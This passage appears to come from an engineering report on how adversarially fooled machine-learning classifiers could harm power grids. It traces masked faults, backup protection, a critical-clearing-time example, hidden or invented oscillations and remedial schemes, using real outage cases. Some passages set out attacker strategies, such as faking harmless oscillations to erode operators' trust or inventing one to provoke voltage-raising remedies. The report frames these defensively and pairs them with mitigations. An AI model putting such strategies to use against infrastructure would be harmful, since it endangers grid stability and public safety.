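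If automatic reclosing does not work, operators may need minutes to restore the line. They first have to decide whether the fault was real, because closing a breaker onto a short circuit would cause a second disturbance. They can compare the classifier's output with recordings from other relays on the line. If they suspect the model was wrong, they should disable its trip output before closing the breaker.

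Quick restoration does not remove the risk that other equipment has already responded. In the historic outage data, further outages followed 18 percent of initial outages lasting less than a minute and 15 percent of longer ones. Many of these outages began with real faults, often in bad weather, so the percentages may not apply to a false trip on a calm day.

After a false trip causes a collapse, reconnecting the original line is only a small part of the work. In Chile, operators reconnected the two corridors between north and south at 00:27, more than nine hours after the first trip. Velar reports that operators restored 90 percent of demand from regulated customers, mostly homes and small businesses, in nine hours, and all demand within 24 hours.

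Equipment that was not involved in the false trip caused much of the delay. Several power stations meant to restart without outside power failed to synchronise with the grid. One of the largest transmission companies lost its SCADA system for three hours, so it could not monitor or control its substations from its control room. Some generators started and then tripped again because voltage or frequency was still unstable. At the Kelar power station, breaker-failure protection disconnected a gas turbine, which then needed six hours of slow turning before it could restart.

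## Tracing a fault that is not cleared in time

A fault that a classifier masks keeps drawing current until another device opens the breakers. At constant current, the heat released is proportional to time, so a fault that lasts 62 cycles at 60 Hz releases more than 15 times as much heat as one that lasts 4 cycles. Until the breakers open, nearby voltage stays low and nearby generators speed up because they cannot deliver their power. To trace a missed trip, an engineer must find out which device acts next, how long it takes and how much equipment it disconnects.

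### What acts when the first relay does not

A transmission line usually has a duplicate relay. *Case Study* (Mulawarman, Arndt and colleagues, 2025) reports that two American utilities, Xcel Energy and Great River Energy, install two sets of relays on each line. Xcel prefers different hardware in each set so that one defect does not disable both. If either set can trip the breaker and an attacker fools a classifier in only one, the other set clears the fault at normal speed.

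Breaker-failure protection covers the case where a breaker sticks. A timer, usually set to 6 to 12 cycles, starts when a relay sends a trip signal. If current is still flowing when the time runs out, the scheme opens the neighbouring breakers.

Remote backup comes from distance relays at other substations. A distance relay typically has several zones. The first trips immediately for faults on most of the relay's own line. The second covers the rest of that line and a little beyond it, and trips after 14 to 30 cycles, according to Mulawarman and colleagues. A third zone can reach across the next line, usually with a delay of 45 to 90 cycles.

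NERC's *Protection System Reliability* (2009) gives typical total times, including breaker movement, for an example substation.

| What clears the fault | Total time | What disconnects |
|---|---|---|
| Either relay on the line | 4 cycles (0.07 s) | The faulted line |
| Breaker-failure protection | 14 cycles (0.23 s) | The faulted line and equipment that shares a busbar or breaker with it |
| Second zone of a remote relay | 22 cycles (0.37 s) | The faulted line and the line that the remote relay protects |
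| Third zone of remote relays | 62 cycles (1.03 s) | Often every line feeding the substation, and any generator there |

The substation's layout determines how much breaker-failure protection disconnects. If each line has one breaker on a common busbar, all the other breakers on that busbar must open. In layouts where two lines share a breaker, the protection may disconnect only one healthy line, but the breaker at that line's far end must open too. Utilities usually send that breaker a trip signal over a communication channel.

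Remote backup generally disconnects the most equipment. In the NERC example, a substation connects a generator and three lines. If a fault occurs on one line and its only relay at that substation does not trip, backup relays disconnect the generator and the other two lines after 62 cycles, so the grid loses four elements instead of one.

### A relay that sends no trip signal

Breaker-failure protection does not help if no relay detects the fault. Without a trip signal the timer never starts, so the clearing time goes from 4 cycles straight to 22 or 62. This could happen if the fooled classifier is the line's only relay, if both sets of relays use the same fooled model, or if the model can block both from tripping.

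Remote relays can also have trouble detecting the fault because other lines add current along the way. Suppose a relay must detect a fault at the far end of the next line, and its own line and the next each have an impedance of 1 ohm. With no other source, the relay calculates 2 ohms. If other lines at the substation in between add 2 amperes for every ampere that passes the relay, the second line carries three times the relay's current. The voltage drop along that line triples, so the relay calculates 1 + 3 = 4 ohms. A relay set to trip below 2.5 ohms would miss this fault.

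Great River's preferred setting relies on breaker-failure protection to remove those other sources first. That works when a breaker sticks, but with a masked fault the sources stay connected and the remote relay may never detect the fault. Mulawarman and colleagues acknowledge that this setting may not give full coverage if a substation loses all its protection, for example when its battery fails. They consider such a loss exceedingly uncommon, and neither utility explicitly designs its protection for it, although Xcel's longer-reaching settings cover it in some cases. Their judgement is about accidental failures such as a dead battery, so it can't be used to estimate how often an attacker might fool every relay on one line.

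A strong fault is usually still cleared, but later and with more of the grid disconnected. It draws enough current for some remote relays to detect it. When their breakers open, the current on the other lines changes, which allows more relays to detect the fault. This takes time because each relay may not start its delay until the previous breaker has opened. In one example with a stuck breaker, the sequence takes about 61 cycles. Great River uses extra logic that starts the final timer earlier and reduces this to 34 cycles.

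### How long a generator can wait

The critical clearing time is the longest a fault can last before a generator loses synchronism, meaning it no longer turns in step with the rest of the grid. Engineers can estimate it with the equal-area criterion, which compares the energy a rotor gains during the fault with the energy it can give back afterwards.

For a single generator connected to a large grid, let δ be the angle by which its rotor leads the grid. The generator delivers Pₑ = Pₘₐₓ sin δ, and the turbine supplies mechanical power Pₘ. The rotor moves according to

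(H / πf) × d²δ/dt² = Pₘ − Pₑ

where f is the grid frequency and H is the energy stored in the rotor at normal speed divided by the generator's rating, expressed in seconds. Power is in per-unit terms, as a fraction of that rating.

This example uses H = 4 seconds, f = 60 Hz and Pₘ = 0.8. The maximum power transfer is 1.6 before and after the fault and zero during it. Before the fault, sin δ₀ = 0.8/1.6, so the starting angle is 30 degrees.

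During the fault the generator delivers nothing, and all the turbine's power goes into speeding up the rotor. Its acceleration is π × 60 × 0.8 / 4, or 37.7 radians per second squared, so

δ = δ₀ + ½ × 37.7 × t²

Once the breakers clear the fault, the generator delivers more power than the turbine supplies, and the rotor slows. It keeps slowing only until the rotor angle δ reaches 150 degrees, where the generator's output, 1.6 sin δ, falls back to the turbine's input of 0.8. If the rotor is still turning faster than the grid when it passes that angle, it speeds up again and loses synchronism.

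At the critical angle δ꜀, the energy gained equals the most that the rotor can give back before 150 degrees. On a graph of power against angle, these energies are two equal areas:

0.8 (δ꜀ − δ₀) = ∫ (1.6 sin δ − 0.8) dδ, from δ꜀ to 150°

With the angles in radians, this gives

cos δ꜀ = 0.5 × 2.094 − 0.866 = 0.181

The critical angle is therefore about 80 degrees. The rotor has to advance 0.865 radians to reach it, which takes

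t꜀ = √(2 × 0.865 / 37.7) ≈ 0.21 s

or slightly less than 13 cycles.

| Clearing | Time | Rotor angle when the fault clears | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line relay, 4 cycles | 0.07 s | 35° | Stays in step |
| Fast breaker-failure scheme, 12 cycles | 0.20 s | 73° | Stays in step |
| Typical breaker-failure scheme, 14 cycles | 0.23 s | 89° | Loses synchronism |
| Remote second zone, 22 cycles | 0.37 s | 175° | Loses synchronism |
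| Remote third zone, 62 cycles | 1.03 s | More than three full turns ahead | Loses synchronism |

A difference of two cycles in the breaker-failure timer decides whether this generator stays connected. Remote backup is far too slow.

The critical time depends on grid conditions. If the turbine supplies only 0.6, the critical time rises to 0.29 seconds and the 14-cycle scheme is fast enough. If the maximum transfer after the fault is 1.2 instead of 1.6, because the backup has disconnected other lines, the critical time falls to 0.16 seconds. Backup protection can therefore act later and also shorten the critical time. An engineer should calculate the critical time for the grid that remains after the backup has operated.

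This example leaves out voltage control, damping and other generators, so planners use full simulations for real decisions. It also assumes that no power gets through during the fault, as in a three-phase short circuit close to the power station. A fault farther away, or on only one phase, lets some power through and leaves more time to clear it before the generator loses synchronism.

As a rough guide, NERC suggests that a critical time of 5 to 20 cycles will probably require fully duplicated protection at the substation. If the critical time is longer, remote backup may be enough. A line with a critical time of 50 cycles can rely on backup that clears every fault within 40 cycles, so a fooled classifier there would cause a wider outage without making generators unstable. The generator in the example has a critical time of about 13 cycles, so it needs a second fast relay that the same attack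 cannot fool.

### Florida, 26 February 2008

A fault in Miami lasted 1.7 seconds, or about 102 cycles, because nothing at the substation could trip. A relay engineer investigating a faulty 138 kV switch had disabled both the primary and the breaker-failure protection (Florida Reliability Coordinating Council [FRCC], 2008). When the switch opened, an arc formed and grew into a three-phase short circuit. The event involved neither an attack nor machine learning, and most of the relays were electromechanical, with no programming or communications.

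With all local protection off, relays at the other ends of the lines had to clear the fault. Nine remote terminals tripped on their second zone. Three others did not, because the current on their lines kept changing as other breakers opened, so relays farther away had to clear the fault. In total, 22 lines opened, and customers near the fault with about 1,350 MW of demand lost power.

Low voltage had meanwhile reduced the electrical output of nearby generators, and their rotors sped up. Frequency in southeast Florida rose to 60.64 Hz, then fell to 59.38 Hz about 1.3 seconds later. The low frequency triggered automatic schemes that disconnected a further 2,273 MW of demand, or roughly 632,000 customers. Together the two losses were about 12 percent of the region's demand at the time.

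Power stations lost about 4,300 MW of generation, about 2,500 MW of it at Turkey Point, the station closest to the fault. Safety systems there shut down both nuclear units because voltage was too low. Farther away, six large combustion turbines tripped as frequency rose. Their controls had cut the fuel as the compressors sped up, and the flames probably went out.

The swings died down within ten seconds, and Florida stayed connected to the rest of the eastern grid. Operators restored most of the automatically disconnected demand within an hour and power to all affected customers within about three hours.

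Using simulations, FRCC investigators found that the long fault was the main cause of the frequency swings, and that the loss of lines, customers and generators had a secondary effect. A study of a masked fault therefore has to include the fault for its full duration, because simulating only the loss of the 22 lines would have missed most of the disturbance.

The fault lasted about eight times as long as the limit in the worked example, yet the region did not break away from the grid. The example assumes that no power gets through during the fault, but generators in Florida could still deliver some. Losing the units closest to the fault may also have removed those most likely to fall out of step. The investigators concluded that the load shedding also appears to have prevented a wider event.

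### How planners study a failed relay

Utilities can study the effects of a missed trip before a fooled classifier causes one. NERC's *TPL-001-5.1*, the North American planning standard, already requires them to simulate a fault together with the failure of a protection component that has no duplicate. In this case, called category P5, a single phase is short-circuited to ground and the fault clears late. The grid must remain stable, without cascading outages. Above 300 kV, planners may not rely on cutting off any customers except those the tripped equipment itself disconnects.

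Le and Kidney write in *TPL-001-5.1 P5 Contingencies and Auditor Expectations* that three disturbances between 2004 and 2008 drew attention to single points of failure in protection. TPL-001-5.1 took effect in July 2023. It widened P5 from specific relay functions to components such as communication systems and station batteries, according to MRO's *ERO Enterprise Endorses Implementation Guidance for Standard TPL-001-5.1*. Since July 2025, utilities whose grids fail the P5 test have had to produce a plan to correct the problem. They can add a duplicate component or choose another remedy. Coyne (2026) reports in *Standards Update* that a successor, TPL-001-6, was in its final ballot in July 2026.

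A three-phase fault with failed protection, as in Florida, counts as an extreme event. *Transmission Planning Reliability Standard TPL-001-5* (Federal Register, 2020) explains that utilities must assess extreme events but must produce corrective plans only for the more common planning events. A utility can therefore pass the P5 test on a line where a masked three-phase fault would make a generator unstable.

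The P5 simulation is a good starting point for studying a fooled classifier. A classifier that is the only fast fault detector on a line seems to fit the standard's description of a single relay with no comparable alternative. A model that can block both relays might count as a single piece of control circuitry, which the standard also lists.

One attack could fool two relays that run copies of the same model. The relays could still count as duplicates, since either would clear the fault if the other broke down, and the utility would then have no P5 case to study for a relay failure. The utility should add its own case, in which both relays fail to trip and only the remaining protection is in service. It should repeat the simulation with a three-phase fault and with the generators near full output.

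The study should also cover more than one line if the same attack could reach several. P5 assumes one fault and one failed component, but a model installed throughout a region could miss faults on several lines during a storm. Some of the remote backup relays might also run the same model.

### Faults that ordinary relays cannot detect

All the backup described so far depends on the fault drawing a large current, which a high-impedance fault, such as a conductor lying on dry ground, does not do. Most high-impedance faults that endanger the public are on distribution lines, which run at lower voltage along streets and through countryside.

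Suppose a distribution line runs at 7,200 volts between each phase and the ground and normally carries 300 amperes. Its relay trips at 600 amperes. A solid short circuit with a total impedance of 2 ohms draws 3,600 amperes, and the relay trips. If the conductor falls onto ground with a resistance of 200 ohms, the fault draws only 36 amperes. Even if this current adds directly to the load, the total is 336 amperes, well below the relay's setting.

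A duplicate relay with the same setting would also miss this fault. Breaker-failure protection would not start without a trip signal, and remote relays would be even less likely to detect the fault because higher resistance makes it look more distant. Mulawarman and colleagues report that Great River checks the coordination of its backup distance relays for faults with up to 5 ohms of resistance, one-fortieth of the resistance in this example. Relays that respond to current returning through the ground are more sensitive, but ordinary differences in load between the phases limit how low they can be set.

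In the formula Xcel uses, the resistance of an arc between conductors is inversely proportional to the current raised to the power 1.4, so if the current falls to a fifth, the resistance rises about 9.5 times. A fault on a weak part of the grid therefore tends to be harder to detect, because it starts with less current and the lower current increases the arc's resistance.

A fault on Great River's system lasted for minutes after a switching device on the high-voltage side of a transformer failed, until the fault had changed enough for protection to clear it. The case shows that a fault can outlast every normal backup delay, although it involved neither a fallen conductor nor a learned model. For such substations, the utility now offers a slower backup that sends an open command through SCADA, which can take up to 15 seconds. A local relay must detect the failure first, so this backup would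 not help with a fallen conductor that no relay had detected.

A learned detector could be useful here because it can respond to the shape of the current as well as its size. An arc on the ground tends to start and stop irregularly, which distorts the waveform from one cycle to the next. Welding equipment, motors and switching can produce similar patterns, so the detector has to distinguish them from a fallen wire. On a very dry surface the current may be close to zero, and then no detector that relies on current alone will find the fault.

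If the detector is the only layer of protection against a low-current fault and an attacker masks that fault, the wire can stay live on the ground until someone reports it or the current rises enough to trip a relay. In the example, the fault releases about 260 kW of heat, which is small compared with the line's load but more than enough to ignite dry grass. The current is too low to threaten a generator's stability, and a transmission operator might notice nothing. The missed trip could kill someone, but a simulation that measured harm only by lost generation or demand would make it look trivial.

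A fallen wire may stay live for minutes or hours, so, as with a long oscillation, the attacker has more time than with a strong fault. Its signal is also weaker, so a smaller change may be enough to hide it, although the classifiers that Cheng and colleagues attacked did not cover fallen wires.

The same wire would have stayed live without a learned detector, so fooling the detector makes matters worse only if the utility relies on it. For example, a dispatcher might give a caller's report of sparks lower priority because the detector has raised no alarm.

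Customers' meters can provide an independent check on the detector. When a conductor breaks, homes beyond the break usually lose power or receive abnormal voltage, and their meters can report this even if someone has altered the measurements at the substation. A cluster of such reports while the detector's output is "normal" should lead the utility to disconnect the line or send a crew at once. The check is less useful if the wire touches the ground without breaking, because customers beyond that point may still have power.

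## Tracing an event or oscillation hidden from operators

When a classifier's answer goes only to a display, an engineer tracing a hidden event has to find out what else would reveal it to operators, and how soon. Operators usually have plenty of other evidence after a short circuit, but they may have very little during an oscillation.

### What a cleared fault leaves behind

Suppose a short circuit occurs on a line carrying 400 MW. The relays clear it within a tenth of a second, but a fooled classifier labels the PMU data "normal". After the next SCADA scan, the operator's screen shows open breakers at both ends of the line, no power on it and higher flows on neighbouring lines. The relays also record the current and voltage during the fault. The operator knows within seconds that the line is out, although finding out why may take longer.

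That delay can still matter because operators have about 30 minutes to make the grid N-1 secure again after such a loss. Ten minutes spent on a wrong explanation uses up a third of that time. If the label is "generator loss", they might start by calling power stations. If it is "normal", they might decide that the relays tripped falsely and close the breakers onto a real short circuit, unless someone checks the relay recordings first.

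| Event the classifier hides | What else shows it | When operators would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Short circuit that relays clear | Breaker positions, changed flows, relay recordings | Within seconds, though the cause may take longer |
| Loss of a generator | Falling frequency, the plant's output on SCADA, a call from the plant | Seconds to minutes |
| Oscillation | PMU curves, irregular SCADA readings, calls from power stations | When someone looks at the curves or calls |

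### The alarm failure of August 2003

Other evidence is useful only if something prompts operators to look at it. At FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, software alerted operators to events on the grid with visual and audible signals. On 14 August 2003 it failed without any sign. The Register (2004) reports that the official investigation listed this silent failure among the direct causes of a blackout that cut off 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. *Line Failure Alarm System May be Cause of Blackout* (Shepard, 2003) reports that FirstEnergy blamed the broken alarms for its failure to notice lines going out of service. IT World Canada reports that investigators found no evidence of sabotage, and the event did not involve machine learning.

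Some warnings reached the control room by other routes. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that a FirstEnergy operator was concerned about low voltage as early as 13:13 and asked for more reactive power. Shepard reports that the organisation monitoring power flows across the region spoke with FirstEnergy at least three times as the problems escalated. Operators can treat such calls as urgent if they know their alarms have failed. Otherwise, they may take a quiet screen as evidence that the caller is mistaken.

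NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, not solely to the alarm processor's failure. The Task Force also criticises FirstEnergy for lacking an effective way to analyse what the next equipment loss would do. Such analysis might have revealed the danger without an alarm. The harm from a fooled classifier would likewise depend on whether operators had another way to discover the problem.

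If the hidden event is a short circuit, the 2003 blackout is closer to a worst case than to a typical result. FirstEnergy's operators lost their alarms altogether, whereas a fooled classifier would hide one event while SCADA continued to report open breakers.

### How often lost tools lead to lost supply

Control rooms lose important tools fairly often, usually without damage to the grid. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) counts 88 losses of energy management system (EMS) functions in 2018, 74 in 2019 and 58 in 2020. An EMS is the software that includes SCADA, alarms and tools for analysing possible failures. The median outage lasted about an hour, and none of the 220 events led to the loss of generation, transmission lines or customer load.

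A record of no losses in 220 events is compatible with a risk of roughly 1 in 74 per event. If each event had the same independent probability p of leading to a loss, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)²²⁰, which is 5 percent when p is about 1.4 percent. The decline from 88 to 58 is weak evidence of improvement, because a 2019 change in reporting rules appears to have led companies to stop reporting some partial failures.

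The record of these outages understates the danger of a fooled classifier for two reasons. Staff who know a tool is down can call neighbouring control rooms, check substations by hand or avoid risky switching, but a fooled classifier appears to be working normally. Tools also tend to fail at times unrelated to the state of the grid, whereas an attacker can wait for a day when operators need the right answer.

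### Why a SCADA display can miss an oscillation

An oscillation may open no breakers and leave average power flows unchanged, so operators have to detect the movement itself. To represent a repeating wave, a set of regular readings needs more than two readings per cycle. If T is the time between readings, the highest frequency they can faithfully show is below

f = 1 / (2T)

Readings taken every 4 seconds can correctly show only oscillations slower than 0.125 Hz, or one swing every 8 seconds. Many oscillations between distant parts of a grid are faster than that, and the readings can make them look like slower ones.

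| Actual oscillation | Time for one swing | What readings exactly 4 seconds apart would show |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 Hz | 10 s | A swing every 10 s, which is correct |
| 0.21 Hz | 4.8 s | A false swing every 25 s |
| 0.24 Hz | 4.2 s | A slow drift up and down every 100 s |
| 0.25 Hz | 4 s | A constant value |
| 0.63 Hz | 1.6 s | A false swing every 8.3 s |

At 0.25 Hz, every reading is taken at the same point in the oscillation's cycle. A line whose power swings between 300 and 500 MW could appear to carry a steady 400 MW or a steady 500 MW, depending on when the scans occur.

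Real scans are less regular, and control rooms receive readings from many devices at different moments. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), describes how oscillations appear in SCADA data as frequent, irregular steps up and down. Software can look for this pattern and identify the generators taking part, but the readings do not show the oscillation's true shape or size. SCADA data can therefore help an operator who already suspects an oscillation, but it is a poor substitute for PMU data.

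A PMU sending 30 reports a second captures 120 points in each cycle of a 0.25 Hz oscillation. If those reports go only to a classifier, fooling it may remove the operators' only clear view of the oscillation. A strong oscillation is much harder to hide if operators can also see the PMU curves, because changes as small as those that fooled the classifier tested by Cheng and colleagues would leave a large swing visible to anyone who looked.

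### How quickly an oscillation can grow

The damping ratio, ζ, describes whether an oscillation dies away or grows. If it stays constant, the size of the swing after t seconds is approximately

A(t) = A₀ e^(−ζωt), where ω = 2πf

and A₀ is the size at the start. A positive ratio makes the swing shrink. EPRI describes a ratio above 5 percent as good practice, and at 0.25 Hz that halves a swing in about 9 seconds. At 1 percent, halving takes 44 seconds.

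A negative ratio makes the swing grow, because generators or their controls add energy to each cycle. For a frequency of 0.25 Hz and a damping ratio of −1 percent, ω is 1.571 radians per second and the growth rate is 0.0157 per second. The swing therefore doubles every

ln 2 / 0.0157 ≈ 44 s

| Time | Size of swing |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 MW |
| 44 s | 40 MW |
| 88 s | 80 MW |
| 132 s | 160 MW |
| 177 s | 320 MW |

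Each swing is only about 6.5 percent larger than the one before, yet the oscillation grows from 20 to 320 MW in three minutes. Suppose a swing of 320 MW would start to trip equipment, and operators need two minutes to reduce the power flow causing the oscillation. An alarm at 40 MW gives them 132 seconds, which is just enough. If a fooled classifier raises no alarm and someone first notices the swings at 160 MW, the operators have 44 seconds.

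In a real grid, the growth rate would change as controls reached their limits or protection systems disconnected equipment. The example is most useful for estimating how much time operators lose when an alarm is missing and the oscillation is still small.

A forced oscillation, by contrast, has a repeating source, such as a valve that keeps opening and closing, and can continue at the same size for as long as that source is active. Operators generally have more time to deal with it, but they need to find and stop the source. Reducing power flows across the grid may do little if a defective controller at one plant is still driving the oscillation. A classifier that correctly reports an oscillation but confuses the two types could therefore lead operators to the wrong remedy.

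### The Eastern Interconnection, 11 January 2019

A forced oscillation spread across the whole eastern North American grid in 2019 after a voltage measurement failed at a power station in Florida. NERC's *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019) traces it to a loose connection in a transformer that supplied measurements to a steam turbine's controls. The event involved neither an attack nor machine learning.

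The false measurement made the turbine appear to produce much less electricity than its steam supply should have generated. Its controls closed a set of steam valves to prevent the turbine from speeding up. Output dropped, the apparent mismatch disappeared and the valves reopened, but the measurement was still wrong, so the cycle repeated about every four seconds. The plant's control system required two of its three power readings to agree, but all three depended on the same faulty transformer, so this check did not catch the error. The protective relays used separate transformers and detected no problem.

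The turbine's output swung by about 200 MW from peak to trough for about 18 minutes. It swung at about 0.25 Hz, close to a frequency at which generators across the eastern grid naturally swing against each other, and power in the New England area, far to the north, swung by about 50 MW.

Reliability coordinators, who oversee large regions of the grid, learned of the oscillation fairly quickly. Some saw it in tools that analyse PMU data, some saw it on SCADA, and others heard about it from power stations whose generators were swinging. But most of their tools could not locate the source. Their shared hotline was out of order, so they called each other one at a time, and some of the information they passed on was wrong. They confirmed the source only several hours after the oscillation had stopped.

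Staff at the plant ended the oscillation by shutting down the turbine. They had faced many alarms and could not see the one that identified the control action responsible. NERC concludes that the coordinators' actions did not help stop the oscillation, so hiding it from them would probably have made little difference to how long it lasted. The case suggests that a widespread oscillation can leave several independent signs, but it is weaker evidence that an alarm in a regional control room will end one.

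The event also complicates the distinction between growing and forced oscillations. The swing at the turbine stayed constant, but its effect grew in some places. At one 230 kV busbar, the voltage swing increased from about 4 to 8 kV, which NERC could not fully explain. The grid's natural oscillation near that frequency was well damped, at about 13 percent, and NERC believes this prevented a stronger resonance. An 18-minute forced oscillation on a poorly damped grid could be far more dangerous.

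Some of the operators' responses might have caused new problems. Operators took several generators off automatic generation control to try to stop the swings or protect the machines. As the oscillation began to subside, some were considering shutting down larger units for safety. A false report of an oscillation could prompt the same actions when there is none.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

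The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal is stronger evidence that responding to oscillations can do harm. The oscillations were real, and no fooled classifier was involved. *Spanish blackout report* says a separate investigation found no sign of a cyberattack.

Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, describes two periods of oscillation in the half hour before the collapse. The first began at 12:03, had a frequency of 0.63 Hz and lasted about five minutes. It stayed within Spain and Portugal, and investigators traced it to the controls of a renewable power plant. The second began at 12:19, had a frequency of 0.21 Hz and lasted about three minutes. Generators in Spain and Portugal swung against generators in eastern Europe, a pattern grid operators already knew well.

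The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, took several steps to stop the oscillations. Most also raised voltage.

| Measure | Intended benefit | Effect on voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnecting 10 transmission lines | A stronger network | Rises, because existing lines carry less current |
| Reducing exports to France | Less power crossing a weak connection | Rises, because lines across Spain carry less current |
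| Disconnecting some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power | Correcting low voltage and improving damping | Rises, because less equipment absorbs reactive power |
| Holding power constant on the direct-current link with France | Preventing the link from following the swings | No direct effect |

Lower current raises voltage because a line then absorbs less reactive power but still produces about the same amount. For example, suppose a 400 kV line produces 60 Mvar of reactive power and has a reactance of 30 ohms. At 1,000 amperes it absorbs 3 × 1,000² × 30 var, or 90 Mvar, so it draws 30 Mvar from the grid. At 500 amperes it absorbs only 22.5 Mvar, so it supplies 37.5 Mvar to the grid. Halving the line's current therefore has the same effect as adding a 67.5 Mvar capacitor bank.

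ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel in March 2026. The final report, as quoted in T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026), says the measures reduced the oscillations but that "their nature led to an increase in voltage in the Iberian power system". The panel's summary, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), adds that voltage stayed within its operational range. About a minute before the blackout, voltage on the 400 kV network was below 420 kV, and the upper limit in Spain was 435 kV.

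The measures therefore reduced the voltage margin but did not breach the limit themselves. From about 12:32, several plants reduced their output by a total of about 500 MW and small generators disconnected, which again lowered the current on the lines. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped on high voltage and disconnected 355 MW of generation. A further 727 MW tripped at 12:33:16, followed by 928 MW a second later. Many of these plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised voltage further and caused more plants to trip.

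Automatic load shedding then made the overvoltage worse by disconnecting customers who were absorbing reactive power, although Bialek reports that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the collapse. Within 90 seconds of the first trips, about 55 million people had lost power.

Operators could have lowered voltage by reconnecting the remaining shunt reactors, but they had to do this manually and ran out of time. About 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. Most renewable plants in Spain could not adjust their reactive power in response to voltage, and some conventional plants absorbed less of it than expected. ENTSO-E attributes the blackout to all these factors together. Bialek gives more weight to the response to the oscillations, arguing that the direct cause was an unexpected interaction between oscillations and voltage stability, which poor voltage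 control made worse.

EPRI is more doubtful that the measures worked even against the oscillations. Its analysis of PMU data found damping ratios of about 1 percent or less during several episodes that day, and it argues that the repeated oscillations show operators were treating symptoms. But a forced oscillation produces a near-zero damping estimate as long as its source is active, whatever the condition of the grid. In Florida in 2019, the estimate during the event was 0.16 percent, although the grid's natural damping was good. A low estimate during an oscillation is also weak evidence about how well a remedy worked afterwards.

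Both investigations had ties to interested parties. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations in Spain, paid for the EPRI review. The ENTSO-E panel included members from the Spanish and Portuguese grid operators, though experts from two unaffected operators led it. EPRI and ENTSO-E still agree that operators' responses affected voltage, so that finding does not depend on choosing between their accounts.

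### How an invented oscillation could provoke the same response

Suppose an attacker makes a classifier report a 0.2 Hz oscillation when there is none. Operators who trust the alarm might reconnect lines and reduce exports, which would raise voltage, as it did in Spain, with no benefit. If the grid already had high voltage and little equipment able to absorb reactive power, these actions would move it closer to a cascade.

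The missed alarm could matter even if the event were not extreme. None of the oscillations before the Iberian blackout met the European criteria for classifying grid incidents, according to the section of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). Operators still had good reason to act, because waiting for an oscillation to become an incident could leave too little time to stop it.

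A false alarm would probably not lead operators to take every step taken in Spain. Operators there disconnected shunt reactors partly because voltage was low during the swings. If the oscillation were invented, SCADA would show ordinary voltage, so operators would have less reason to disconnect reactors and might question the alarm.

Operators could also look at the PMU curves. A perturbation just large enough to fool a classifier may not look like a convincing oscillation on a screen. An attacker who controlled the whole PMU stream could fake a convincing one, but could then deceive the operators without fooling a classifier.

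Neighbouring operators can also help check an alarm. A 0.2 Hz oscillation between Spain and eastern Europe should appear in French measurements, and the Spanish and French operators follow a shared procedure for dealing with it. If the French operator sees nothing, the alarm is suspect. But a real local oscillation, like the one at 12:03, may not appear in other countries' measurements, so a utility should use PMUs at several nearby substations to confirm a local alarm.

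The response would usually do much less damage than it did in 2025. EPRI reports that in December 2016 operators quickly suppressed an oscillation by reducing power transfers between Spain and France. On a day when voltage control is strong, responding to a false oscillation might only reduce exports. The risk arises when a false alarm prompts a remedy that the grid cannot safely tolerate at that moment.

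Utilities can reduce this risk by choosing remedies that are safer when the alarm is wrong. EPRI suggests starting hydroelectric generators equipped with stabilisers, which damp power swings. These generators can also help control voltage. EPRI found no explanation in the public reports of why Red Eléctrica did not use this option, so it is uncertain whether enough units were ready. Where available, these generators would help damp a real oscillation, and starting them would do less harm than reconnecting lines if the oscillation did not exist.

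Operators also need time to see what each action has done. EPRI counted more than 100 manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 shunt reactors, reconnected 5 lines and twice changed the voltage setting of a direct-current link. The tools that calculate the effects of possible failures typically update every 5 to 15 minutes, so such rapid switching can leave operators relying on out-of-date results. An attacker may therefore cause harm just by faking an event that makes operators hurry.

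### False alarms and operators' trust

A classifier that monitors the grid all day can produce many false alarms even with a low error rate. If it examines consecutive 12-second windows, it makes 7,200 decisions a day. An error rate of 0.1 percent would give about 7 false alarms a day, or 216 in a 30-day month. If a serious oscillation occurs once a month, operators would have to find one real warning among more than 200 false ones.

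Requiring three positive windows in a row would delay a real alarm by 24 seconds, enough time for the oscillation in the earlier example to grow by about 46 percent. The rule would also give little protection against an attacker who could maintain the false pattern for 36 seconds.

People may check alarms less carefully when false ones are frequent. EPRI describes a related problem, the normalisation of deviance, in which operators become less sensitive to repeated violations of limits because earlier ones had no serious consequences. It raises this in discussing the Spanish grid, which had a history of high voltage, and notes that operators did not switch to more cautious operation after high voltage disconnected some customers at about 10:30. EPRI does not measure how much habit influenced those decisions or test how operators respond to a classifier's false alarms.

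Staff at the Florida plant received several genuine alarms but still needed 18 minutes to decide on a shutdown, partly because the alarms did not lead them to the cause. Adding a correct oscillation alarm to a crowded screen may therefore help operators less than its accuracy suggests.

An attacker could exploit this loss of trust by faking harmless oscillations for several weeks, then waiting for a real one. If operators had learned to dismiss the alarm, the attacker would not need to alter any data during the real event. Switching off the classifier would stop the false alarms but could also leave a real oscillation unnoticed, unless operators had another way to detect it.

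A simple detector that measures swing size at several PMUs could provide that second view. EPRI recommends separate alarm thresholds for large oscillations and for smaller ones that persist. If the display also shows the curves that triggered each alarm, operators can check a suspicious label in seconds, before they change anything on the grid.

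## Tracing a wrong signal into a remedial action scheme

*Nordic perspective on System Integrity Protection Schemes in relation to capacity allocation* (2025) describes a remedial action scheme (RAS) as an input that detects a disturbance, an output that corrects the problem, and some logic in between. A learned model could be used at several points along that path, and its mistakes would have different effects at each.

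### From measured flow to a tripped generator

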